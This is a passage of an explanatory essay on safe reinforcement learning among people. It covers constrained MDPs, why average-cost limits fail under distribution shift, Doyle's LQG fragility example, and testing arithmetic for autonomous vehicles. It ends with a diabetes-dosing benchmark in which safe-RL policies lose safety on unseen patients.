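# Safe reinforcement learning among people: why safety guarantees must hold when the model of the world is badly wrong

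## What is a safety guarantee for a learning system that acts among people?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers apply it to robots, self-driving cars, power grids and medical treatment, where a bad action can hurt people. A safety guarantee for such a system is a claim, supported by a proof or statistical evidence, that the system will avoid specified harmful situations, or enter them only rarely, as long as certain conditions hold. Even a correct guarantee can do little to protect a pedestrian if its conditions are those of a training simulator.

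At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot rolled onto a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. This does not show that reinforcement learning was at fault, since Starship described an error in reading a signal. But the accident arose from an odd combination of circumstances and hurt people who had nothing to do with the delivery.

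### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a company trains such a robot by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the software receives the *state*, which consists of the robot's position and speed, the colour of the signal, and the positions and speeds of the people nearby. It then selects an *action*, such as slowing down or turning. The world moves to a new state, and the software receives a *reward*, a number calculated with a formula the designers wrote. They might give 100 points for a delivered parcel and subtract one for every second on the road. The rule that selects an action in each state is the *policy*, usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) uses chess to explain that this approach suits tasks where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not.

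The standard mathematical form is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five items: a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each policy $\pi$ then has an expected return,

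$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This is the average of the discounted total reward over all the ways a journey might go. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest $J$.

This model represents people only through $P$, which includes the probabilities of where the man with the pram and the cyclist who never brakes will be one step later. If people begin to behave differently, $P$ changes, and a $J$ calculated under the old $P$ no longer applies to the street.

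Designers specify safety by choosing a *failure set* $F$, the states that must never occur. For the robot, $F$ might hold every state in which it touches a person. A guarantee covers only the harms that the designers include in $F$. The injured people in Tallinn fell inside a bus, so a failure set containing only contact between robot and person would have missed all of their injuries. A better set would include states in which the robot stands in the path of a moving vehicle.

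Designers could simply subtract points for each failure. The trouble, as Kushwaha and colleagues note, is that someone must tune the size of the penalty, and a penalty does not ensure that any particular safety limit holds. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. It adds a separate *cost* function $c(s,a)$, for example 1 whenever the robot enters $F$ and 0 otherwise, together with a limit $d$:

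$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\big]\le d.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$. Many algorithms solve this by training the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. They raise the weight $\lambda$ when the average cost exceeds $d$, lower it when the average cost falls below $d$, and keep training until the policy and $\lambda$ settle. The final $\lambda$ therefore reflects experience with only the $P$ used in training.

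### Supervisors, users and bystanders

The phrase "humans in the loop" is common in writing about automation, but it blurs a difference that matters here, between people who can intervene in a system's decisions and people who are only affected by them. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez use it for people who can override the software's actions or shape its reward. Chriat and Sun (2023) also use it in *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty*, but their example is a self-driving car among moving pedestrians, who cannot override the car's actions.

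A *supervisor* watches the system and can intervene. For the delivery robot this might be an employee at a remote screen. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) divides the roles more finely, into supervisors, operators, mechanics, peers and bystanders. For safety, the supervisor, operator and mechanic can be treated as one group because all three can control the machine in some way.

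A *user* or *patient* receives the service and has normally agreed to it. In medicine, this person is also the system being controlled. When software sets insulin doses, the patient's metabolism determines the transition probabilities $P$, so $P$ differs from patient to patient.

A *bystander* neither controls the robot nor has an interest in its task. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) defines a bystander as someone who does not share the robot's task or goal but occupies space that overlaps its workspace. Most bystanders have not been told what they can do around the machine. The Tallinn bus passengers barely fit the paper's definition, since they met the robot only briefly, from inside another vehicle that they were not driving.

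A supervisor can help keep a learning system safe, and a patient can weigh a risk and accept it. A bystander can do neither, so a safety guarantee for a robot on a public pavement has to work without the cooperation, training or consent of the people it protects.

### Noise, ignorance and change

The robot's model of the street can mislead it in three ways, and more data of the same sort cures only one of them.

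Suppose one pedestrian in fifty stops halfway across to look at a phone. The designers may know that rate exactly and still be unable to predict which pedestrian will do it. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise. Now suppose the training data contain very few wheelchair users, so the designers have only a poor estimate of how wheelchair users move. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, or ignorance. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) makes the usual distinction that gathering data reduces ignorance but not noise. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, point out that Markov decision processes handle noise well but do not robustly account for ignorance. This is because each entry of $P$ is a single exact number, whether it rests on a million observations or on ten.

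With change, the designers may have known $P$ perfectly at first, but it later stops being true. The general term is *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. One form is *covariate shift*, in which the mix of situations changes but each situation unfolds as before, as when winter brings more trips in the dark. In another form, the same situation begins to unfold differently, as when pedestrians who used to step aside now expect the robot to stop. If they changed because of what the robot does, the shift is *policy-induced*.

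Ignorance of the world and change in the world need different remedies. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses sampled transitions to build a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence, and the set shrinks toward the true model as samples accumulate. This is the right way to handle ignorance, but it gives no protection against change, because the "true" model describes the world that produced the samples. A robot with ten million observations from spring would end up with a very small set of models, all close to how the world behaved in spring.

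When Chriat and Sun write of "unknown unknowns" in deployment and of "drastic" uncertainty, they are referring to changes in the world. "Drastic" has no numerical meaning until someone decides how far the world may move from the estimate before the guarantee no longer holds.

### Four requirements that share the name "safe"

The literature uses "safe" loosely. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found four meanings: performing consistently, respecting constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. "Robust" matches only the first. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model $P$ with a set of possible models and maximises the worst-case return over that set. *DR-SAC* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both take this approach. It protects pedestrians only to the extent that the reward includes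 them. A constrained Markov decision process sets an explicit limit on harm but assumes a single $P$. Combining an explicit limit with a set of possible models gives stronger requirements than either process alone.

The weakest of the four requirements in common use is the limit on *average cost*, $J_c(\pi)\le d$, the constraint given above. If each collision has a cost of 1, without discounting, and $d$ is 0.001 per trip, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day can cause ten collisions a day and still comply. All ten can happen at one badly lit crossing, because the average doesn't depend on where collisions occur. Discounting also gives later collisions less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts about 13 per cent as much as one at the start. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety constraints into three levels and put limits on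 expected cost in the lowest, where the system encourages safety but does not guarantee it.

A limit on *failure probability* caps the chance that the robot enters the failure set at any point in a trip of $H$ steps:

$$\Pr_{\pi,P}\left[\exists\, t\le H:\ s_t\in F\right]\le\delta.$$

This permits a fraction $\delta$ of trips to end in failure, and it counts a brief graze the same as a long entanglement. It is not always stricter than a limit on an average. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so an undiscounted cap on that number also caps the failure probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes how researchers use this inequality to replace the probability constraint with the expected-number constraint, which is easier to handle. A failure probability is easy to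 interpret if it is clear whether it applies to a step or a whole trip. If every step is safe with probability 99.9 per cent and failures are independent, a trip of 1,000 steps has only about a 37 per cent chance of having no failures.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations. The strictest require the cost to stay under its limit at every step with probability one, but even these assume a single transition function. If pedestrians in the model never run, a policy that would hit a running child can still satisfy the constraint, because a running child has probability zero in the model.

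The third requirement removes this loophole by demanding *no failure in any world of an uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\forall P'\in\mathcal{U}:\quad \Pr_{\pi,P'}\left[\exists\, t\le H:\ s_t\in F\right]=0.$$

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the set-up as a game. The robot's policy picks actions, an imaginary adversary picks transition probabilities from the set, and the policy is acceptable only if it meets the specification against every possible adversary. Their version allows a small failure probability instead of zero. Control engineers have long used a similar approach, in which a robust controller must stay stable under every disturbance within a bound fixed beforehand. The requirement ignores how often a given world occurs, so if the set includes pedestrians who run at three metres per second, the robot must be safe around them however rare they are. It places no restriction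 on the robot's behaviour outside the set, so it does not protect a child on a scooter at five metres per second. If a designer widens the set to include every conceivable child, the only policy that qualifies may be to leave the robot in the depot.

The last requirement is *distributionally robust*. It starts from a distribution $\hat q$ estimated from data, for instance of how suddenly pedestrians change direction, and asks that a limit hold for every distribution $q$ within a distance $\rho$ of it:

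$$\forall q\ \text{with}\ D(q,\hat q)\le\rho:\quad \Pr_{\pi,q}\left[\exists\, t\le H:\ s_t\in F\right]\le\delta.$$

If the data suggest that one pedestrian in a thousand steps out without looking, the limit might have to hold even if the true figure is one in a hundred. Such a limit allows for moderate errors in the estimated frequencies, but it still permits the robot to fail at the tolerated rate $\delta$. *Fuz-RL* (2026) similarly uses an average-cost budget that must hold for all transition models within a set distance of the estimated one. Chriat and Sun's filter corrects each proposed action so that a safety condition holds in expectation under the worst nearby distribution of disturbances. Particular disturbances can still violate that condition, so this guarantee is weaker than one that rules out failure in every world of a set.

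The appropriate requirement depends on the harm. Strict limits suit cases where one violation is catastrophic, and softer limits suit preferences or recoverable slips such as going slightly too fast, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025).

### The argument in premises

Chriat and Sun write in their opening sentence that safety must not be compromised when there are "drastic model uncertainties (e.g., distributional shift), especially with humans in the loop". They offer this as motivation and do not defend it, and their experiments use simulated cars and a simulated quadcopter, with no people.

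1. Harm to people can be irreversible.
2. The conditions of deployment differ from those of training in ways that nobody knows beforehand.
3. People add to that difference, because they vary, change their habits and react to the system.
4. A promise conditional on the training distribution does not apply once conditions have left that distribution.

A safety guarantee that holds only when the system's model of the world is accurate does not cover the cases that matter most. A system that can injure people needs a guarantee that also holds across a stated range of conditions in which the model is wrong.

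Conventional algorithms are built on the assumption that a system can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues observe that this is false wherever an agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action. A robot that learns by trial and error has to be able to keep trying after a mistake. Still, irreversibility alone cannot establish that the acceptable failure rate is zero, since cities tolerate cars even though cars kill people. The next section explains what irreversibility does establish against relying on averages.

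The premises about deployment and about people are empirical, and later sections test both. Medicine already offers some evidence for the premise about deployment. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found that diabetes dosing policies that met their safety constraints when trained in a simulator frequently broke them on unseen patients. The unseen patients differed from the training patients, but they did not change their behaviour in response to the software, whereas pedestrians might.

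The fourth premise is a point of logic. It shows only that a lapsed guarantee gives no grounds for expecting a robot to behave well, although the robot may continue to do so.

The second half of the conclusion rests on two assumptions beyond the four premises: that a wider guarantee is achievable without too great a sacrifice, and that there is no easier way to supply the missing safety, such as an attentive supervisor. Later sections test these assumptions as well. The wider guarantee would still be conditional. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement, and an uncertainty set is one more assumption. A robot that is safe for every pedestrian moving below three metres per second has a better guarantee than one that is safe for the average pedestrian in a simulator, but that guarantee still depends on a speed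 limit that somebody chose.

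## Why is a good average not enough?

The usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning, $J_c(\pi)\le d$, limits a policy's average cost. A policy can meet that limit even if its harm is concentrated in a few terrible trips. The same policy, unchanged, can also meet the limit this year and break it next year.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the designers of a delivery robot give each trip a harm score and allow an expected score of at most 0.01 per trip. Under policy A, the robot passes people slightly too closely on every trip, which scores 0.01. Under policy B, it drives perfectly except that once in 10,000 trips it hits somebody hard, which scores 100. Since $100 \times 1/10{,}000 = 0.01$, both policies have the same expected score and meet the limit.

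B will probably look better than A in testing. Over 1,000 test trips, it has about a 90 per cent chance of hitting nobody ($0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.905$), in which case its measured cost is zero, against 0.01 for A. Training has the same problem, because the algorithm uses the measured average cost to adjust the weight $\lambda$ on cost. If it measures that average over batches of 100 trips, about 99 batches in every 100 contain no collision and lower the weight. The remaining batch has an average cost of 1, a hundred times the limit.

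A defender of averages could reasonably reply that if a collision really is 10,000 times as bad as a close pass, A and B are equally good, and anyone who prefers A should give collisions a higher cost. With a cost of 10,000 per collision, B's average would be 1 and it would fail. But the judgment then depends on a number that nobody knows how to set, and it assumes that one person's uneventful trips can offset another person's injury.

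A good average is not enough when some harms are irreversible. A customer whose parcel comes late on Monday may get one early on Tuesday, so the average over a year fairly describes that customer's experience. A pedestrian killed by a delivery robot has no later trips, and the thousands of uneventful trips in the fleet's average happened to other people. Irreversibility also makes it harder to correct a bad estimate. A company can watch its robots for a month and adjust its estimate of delivery times, but it would discover an error in its estimated death rate only after people had died. Designers therefore need evidence about the rare, terrible outcome itself before deployment.

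A separate cap on the probability of a collision, say 1 in 100,000 per trip, would reject B and accept A. But that cap is still an average over whatever conditions the robot meets.

### When the mix of conditions changes

Take a robot that fails once in a million trips in familiar conditions, such as dry daylight, and once in a thousand trips in rare ones, such as glare on a wet road at night. If a fraction $w$ of trips takes place in the rare conditions, the overall failure rate is

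$$p(w)=(1-w)\cdot 10^{-6}+w\cdot 10^{-3}.$$

When $w$ is 1 per cent, the robot fails on about 11 trips in a million. If the company then moves its business to winter evenings and $w$ rises to 30 per cent, the robot fails on about 301 trips in a million, some 27 times as many, even though its policy and its behaviour in each situation have not changed.

Even when the rare conditions make up only 1 per cent of trips, they cause 91 per cent of the failures. Making the robot ten times safer in dry daylight would lower the overall failure rate by about 8 per cent, while halving its failures on wet nights would lower it by about 45 per cent. Yet ordinary training draws 99 per cent of its trips from the familiar conditions, where little risk remains.

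A limit that holds in each condition separately still holds when the mix of conditions changes. If the robot fails at most once in a thousand trips in every condition, its overall failure rate cannot exceed one in a thousand, whatever the mix. Robust decision processes, which a later section explains, build on this idea.

Training against an average limit can make a policy more sensitive to the mix of situations it meets, because the optimiser uses whatever slack the average leaves. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies what happens when only the starting states change. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy is best from every starting state. This is no longer true when average cost is constrained, and a policy that is best for one mix of starting states may be poor, or break the constraint, for another.

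Tercan and Ozay's example is a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance upright above a body of water. The constraints limit the time the pendulum spends under water and the energy the motor uses. They computed the best policy for a pendulum that nearly always starts upright. Balancing the pendulum from there takes very little force, so the policy uses almost none of its energy budget in typical runs. From other starting positions, the same policy applies far too much force. It still meets the energy limit if those starts are rare, because the limit applies only to the average. Under most other mixes of starting positions, the policy exceeded the limit.

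They then drew 100 random mixes of starting positions and counted how often each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best achievable reward. The policy for upright starts did so in 33 per cent of the mixes, and a policy computed for all starting positions equally did so in 51 per cent. A policy computed for a pendulum that starts hanging down succeeded in only 1 per cent, but it generally stayed within its limits and lost reward through caution. The physics never changed in these tests, so changing the mix of starting positions was enough to cause these failures.

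### Optimal on average and close to unstable

A policy that is optimal on average can also fail completely when one number in its model is very slightly wrong. Control engineers have known this since 1978, from an example simple enough to work out by hand.

In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, the system's state changes linearly with its current value and the control applied, the cost grows with the square of the deviation and of the control effort, and Gaussian noise affects both the system and its sensor. The controller with the lowest long-run average cost has an exact formula. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the noisy measurements, then multiplies that estimate by fixed gains to produce a command. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning in which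 the reward is the negative of the cost and the controller has only partial information about the state.

Engineers had some reason to expect such controllers to be robust. If the controller can measure the whole state perfectly, the optimal design stays stable even when the motor is only half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. John Doyle, who was working for Honeywell, asked whether any such safety margin survives once the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter. He found a counterexample in which the margin can be as small as one likes. It has two state variables, and the sensor sees only the first:

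$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+m\,u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v.$$

Here $u$ is the command, $w$ a random disturbance, $v$ the sensor noise and $m$ the strength of the motor, which the designer believes to be exactly 1. Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The cost is $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The optimal feedback gain is $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$, which rises with the weight $q$ on deviations. The optimal filter gain is $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, which rises with the strength $\sigma$ of the expected disturbances.

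Now let $m$ differ slightly from 1. The filter still predicts the effect of each command as if $m$ were 1, so its estimate is wrong by an amount proportional to the command. The filter gain and the feedback gain both amplify that error as it travels round the loop and comes back as another command. The error therefore enters the conditions for stability multiplied by the product $df$, and the system can be stable only if

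$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}.$$

With $d=f=100$, the system becomes unstable if the motor is more than 0.01 per cent stronger than assumed, or about 1 per cent weaker. Larger gains shrink this range towards zero. Even with the smallest possible gains, $d=f=4$, the motor can be only 6.25 per cent stronger or 12.5 per cent weaker. Outside the range, the deviations grow without limit, and so does the average cost that the design was supposed to minimise.

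Doyle's system is unusual because each disturbance affects both variables equally and at the same time. Venkataraman and Seiler also list several ways to restore the margin, including $H_\infty$ control, which means designing for the worst case. But the example shows that being optimal on average does not guarantee a controller any margin, so designers have to check for one or build it in.

Learning from experience does not avoid the problem. Venkataraman and Seiler converted Doyle's system to discrete time steps, where the optimal controller is stable only for motor strengths between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the assumed value. They then used reinforcement learning to find a policy, without giving the algorithm the system's equations. The best policy performed about 8 per cent worse than the optimal controller and was stable only between 0.9633 and 1.0109, so a motor 1.1 per cent too strong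 would have destabilised it. They add that such a policy, trained on one robot, could fail on others of the same model because of ordinary manufacturing differences.

Training with stronger random disturbances made the margin smaller on Doyle's system. These disturbances push on the system from outside, whereas an error in the model changes how the system responds to the policy's own commands. Randomly varying the strength of those commands by up to 40 per cent during training did widen the margin, but larger variations reduced average performance more.

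More data would help to estimate $m$ more precisely, but fragile systems need a great deal of it. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove a lower bound on the excess cost of any method that learns a controller from recorded data, once the data set is large enough. In their version of Doyle's example, the sensor noise and the weight on control effort shrink together, and the bound grows in proportion to their common value raised to the power $-3/2$. Making that value 100 times smaller therefore requires about 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost. Lee and colleagues remark that the control engineers' insight is "largely absent" from recent work on reinforcement learning.

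None of these systems includes people. But a robot that moves through a crowd relies on an estimate of how strongly people respond when it edges forward, which plays much the same role as $m$. That estimate is very unlikely to be accurate to within 1 per cent.

### What a clean test record proves

If neither the average nor the model can be trusted, the obvious remedy is to test the finished policy for a long time. Suppose each trip fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trips without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out any $p$ so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest remaining $p$ satisfies

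$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is nearly $-p$, which gives $p\approx 3/n$, known as the *rule of three*. If a robot has made 3,000 trips without a failure, we can conclude that it probably fails less than once in 1,000 trips, but nothing stronger.

When disasters are rare, the rule requires an enormous amount of testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher than theirs, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet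 had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

That task is easier because it assumes a perfect record. The same hundred cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take some 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that they cause 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. The better a system gets, the longer it takes to show how good it is. Testing does work for common events such as injuries, since 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months of driving, would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

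Earlier evidence about the car can shorten the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayesian statistics to combine that evidence with the driving record. In one example, this cuts the distance the car must drive without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million, though the reduction is only as reliable as the earlier evidence.

More basically, the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, however many miles the robot covers. The robot that fails on 11 trips in a million would need a clean record of about 273,000 trips to establish that rate. Only about 2,730 of those trips would fall on the rare wet winter nights, so for them the rule of three gives a bound of roughly one failure in 900, which is 100 times weaker than the overall bound. For a condition that never came up in testing, $n$ is zero and there is no bound.

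The company could deliberately send the robot out on wet nights. Three thousand clean trips there would give a bound of one in a thousand for those conditions, however rare they are in normal use. This method works well, but only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

A change of season can strip a safety record of most of its value as evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much a self-driving car's winter record can support a claim about the same car, in the same city, in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, yet 1,000 clean scenarios from winter replace only about 120 from summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable. The example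 is also a favourable case, since dangerous situations fall from 14 per cent of the total in winter to 9 per cent in summer. An assessor who suspects that the new conditions are worse cannot use the argument.

Changes to the software cause a similar problem. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that altering a car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from the miles it has already driven. A company that improves its policy every month therefore always relies partly on the record of a system it no longer uses.

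### The people harmed by waiting

Demanding more than a good average also harms people. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued this about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so replacing them with even slightly safer self-driving cars saves lives immediately. These cars also improve with experience, so deploying them early makes them safer sooner. A regulator who waits for near-perfect cars allows deaths that imperfect ones would have prevented.

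They quantified this with a model of 500 possible futures, described in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one future, cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early deployment saved more lives over the long term in every future they tried. It also saved more in the short term in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a company developing autonomous vehicles and states that he had no influence on the work.

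One reply is that a better average can hide a higher risk for some people. Suppose 1,000 people die on the roads each year, 700 of them in cars and 300 on foot. New cars cut deaths among people in cars to 500 but raise pedestrian deaths to 400. Total deaths fall by 10 per cent, while deaths rise by a third among pedestrians, who didn't buy the cars. This reply works only if some group ends up worse off. Human drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking them, so replacing those drivers with cars that are safer for everyone wrongs nobody, even if the cars are imperfect.

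Failures can also happen together. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but thousands of cars may run the same policy. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on a given day. There will be about ten crashes a day, which hospitals can plan for. The average is the same if a shared flaw makes all 10,000 cars crash on one day in a thousand. Shared software also lets one update repair every car at once, but that repair would come after the crashes.

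The most damaging reply, I think it fair to say on the arithmetic, is that the 10 per cent may not last.

 

If the robot from the earlier example is 10 per cent safer than a human when rare conditions make up 1 per cent of trips, it loses that advantage once they reach 1.12 per cent, assuming the human's failure rate stays the same. Humans also do worse on wet nights, so the real threshold would be higher, but a lead that small depends heavily on the mix of conditions.

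A small improvement on the average human driver is also nearly impossible to confirm. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that self-driving cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that they cause 10 per cent fewer deaths than people, and a little over 1 billion to show that they cause half as many. A rule that admits cars that are 10 per cent better would in practice admit cars that somebody *believes* are 10 per cent better. A stricter threshold leads to more deaths by delaying the cars, as Kalra and Groves calculate, but it also leaves room for the belief to be wrong. According to RAND's article, there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. Kalra warns in the same article that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and puts the right threshold "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

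Kalra and Groves are right to compare deploying a system with what would happen otherwise. For cars, the alternative is tens of thousands of deaths a year, so demanding zero failures would be indefensible. Their argument is weaker for a pavement robot that replaces a courier on foot, because such couriers kill hardly anyone. Their critics are right that a lower death rate is a reason to deploy only if it holds in the conditions of use and for the people exposed. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a regulator can accept a failure rate well above zero and still require that it hold at night, in winter and for pedestrians as well as passengers.

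Measured crash rates from driverless fleets, which the next section covers, now supply some of the evidence that was missing in 2017. Kalra and Paddock had already suggested gathering it through pilot studies, with regulators revising the rules as results come in. A pilot with 50 cars limits a shared flaw to those 50 cars and collects its miles on real streets, but a summer without crashes in one city is little evidence of how the cars will perform in another city's winter.

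## What happens when systems that were safe on average meet new conditions?

A simulator gives the cleanest measure of how much safety a policy loses in new conditions, because researchers can change the person the policy serves and keep everything else the same. Kwon and colleagues did this in the diabetes benchmark mentioned earlier. Public roads are a less controlled test, but they involve real people, and driverless cars have now covered enough miles for their crash rates to be meaningful.

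### 17,000 days with one patient

A person with diabetes has to keep their blood glucose within limits. Insulin lowers it and carbohydrate raises it, both with a delay. Too much glucose damages the body over years, while too little can quickly cause a seizure or unconsciousness. The software in the benchmark advises patients when to take extra insulin and when to eat.

The simulator is a set of differential equations that track food through the gut, insulin from the skin into the blood, and glucose between blood and tissue. It is based on the UVA/Padova simulator, which American drug regulators accept for computer-based trials. Its 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, and each can have Type 1 diabetes, Type 2 with an insulin pump, or Type 2 without one. The patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb and clear it, and the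 software cannot observe these differences directly.

Every five minutes the policy receives 14 numbers, including the glucose sensor's reading and trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin, an amount of carbohydrate, both or neither. The simulator itself blocks some dangerous recommendations, such as insulin when glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), so even an otherwise unprotected policy has some safeguards.

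Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms built for constrained Markov decision processes. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO use the method explained earlier, adjusting a weight on cost during training. CPO restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays under the limit. PCPO and CUP first improve the reward, then move the policy back towards meeting the cost limit. CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost. FOCOPS solves a constrained problem at each update using only first derivatives.

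For each age group and type of diabetes, each algorithm trained a policy on a single virtual patient. Training lasted five million steps, the equivalent of about 17,000 separate days. The researchers then froze the policies and ran them for seven days at a time on the nine other patients in the group.

They judged the results by two clinical measures. *Time in range* is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The *risk index* gives each glucose level $G$ a score and averages the scores:

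$$r(G)=10\left[1.509\left((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\right)\right]^2.$$

The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and about 7.7 at either edge of the range. It reaches about 18 at 54 mg/dL, the threshold for severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose).

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
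| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The safety targets were a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none of those seven met either target on unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. With CPO, patients' time outside the range rose from about 3 hours a day to about 5.6.

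Changing the patient mattered more than changing the algorithm. On unseen patients, the best and worst of the seven algorithms were less than 4 points apart, while each algorithm lost more than twice that gap when switched to those patients.

PCPO was the exception, doing slightly better on new patients than on those it trained on. It never learned to control glucose, so it had no good performance to lose. Its test runs also took about a fifth as long as the others, probably because the simulation stops when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL. A small gap between training and deployment is therefore reassuring only if the policy was safe in training.

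### How much to read into the gap

The policies trained on single days but were tested over whole weeks, so the gap could come from the longer run as well as the new patient. According to an appendix, the results for the training patients also come from seven-day runs. If that includes the results in the table, the policies handled the longer run, and the loss comes from the change of patient alone.

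Training on only one patient makes this a harsh test. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce, but a company with a simulator would train on every virtual patient it had. They did not run a version with five or nine training patients, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the gap more variety would close. None of the eight algorithms was designed to handle a set of possible patients. The result is evidence against the standard method, which trains to an average limit in one fixed world, but it doesn't show how well robust training would have done.

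The unseen patients might also be harder to treat. Training a policy on one of them would test this, but the benchmark does not include that test, so the evidence is indirect. For Type 2 patients with pumps, two of the same policies reached 93 and 95 per cent of time in range once the researchers added a safety component, so good control was possible, but the policies alone did not achieve it. For Type 1 patients the best result was about 86 per cent, so it is less clear how much of their gap a better policy could close.

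A "violation" in the table means missing a clinical target, so the table also doesn't show whether the policies broke the limit they trained under, $J_c(\pi)\le d$. The clinical measures matter more to a patient than that limit does.

The study was done entirely in simulation. The main experiments assume that patients follow all accepted advice, and the policy receives the next scheduled meal in advance. Real patients skip doses, eat unplanned snacks and fall ill, so a deployed system would probably face larger changes than those tested. One of the three researchers works for Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, and the paper states that its views are not the company's.

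### A forecast for every dose

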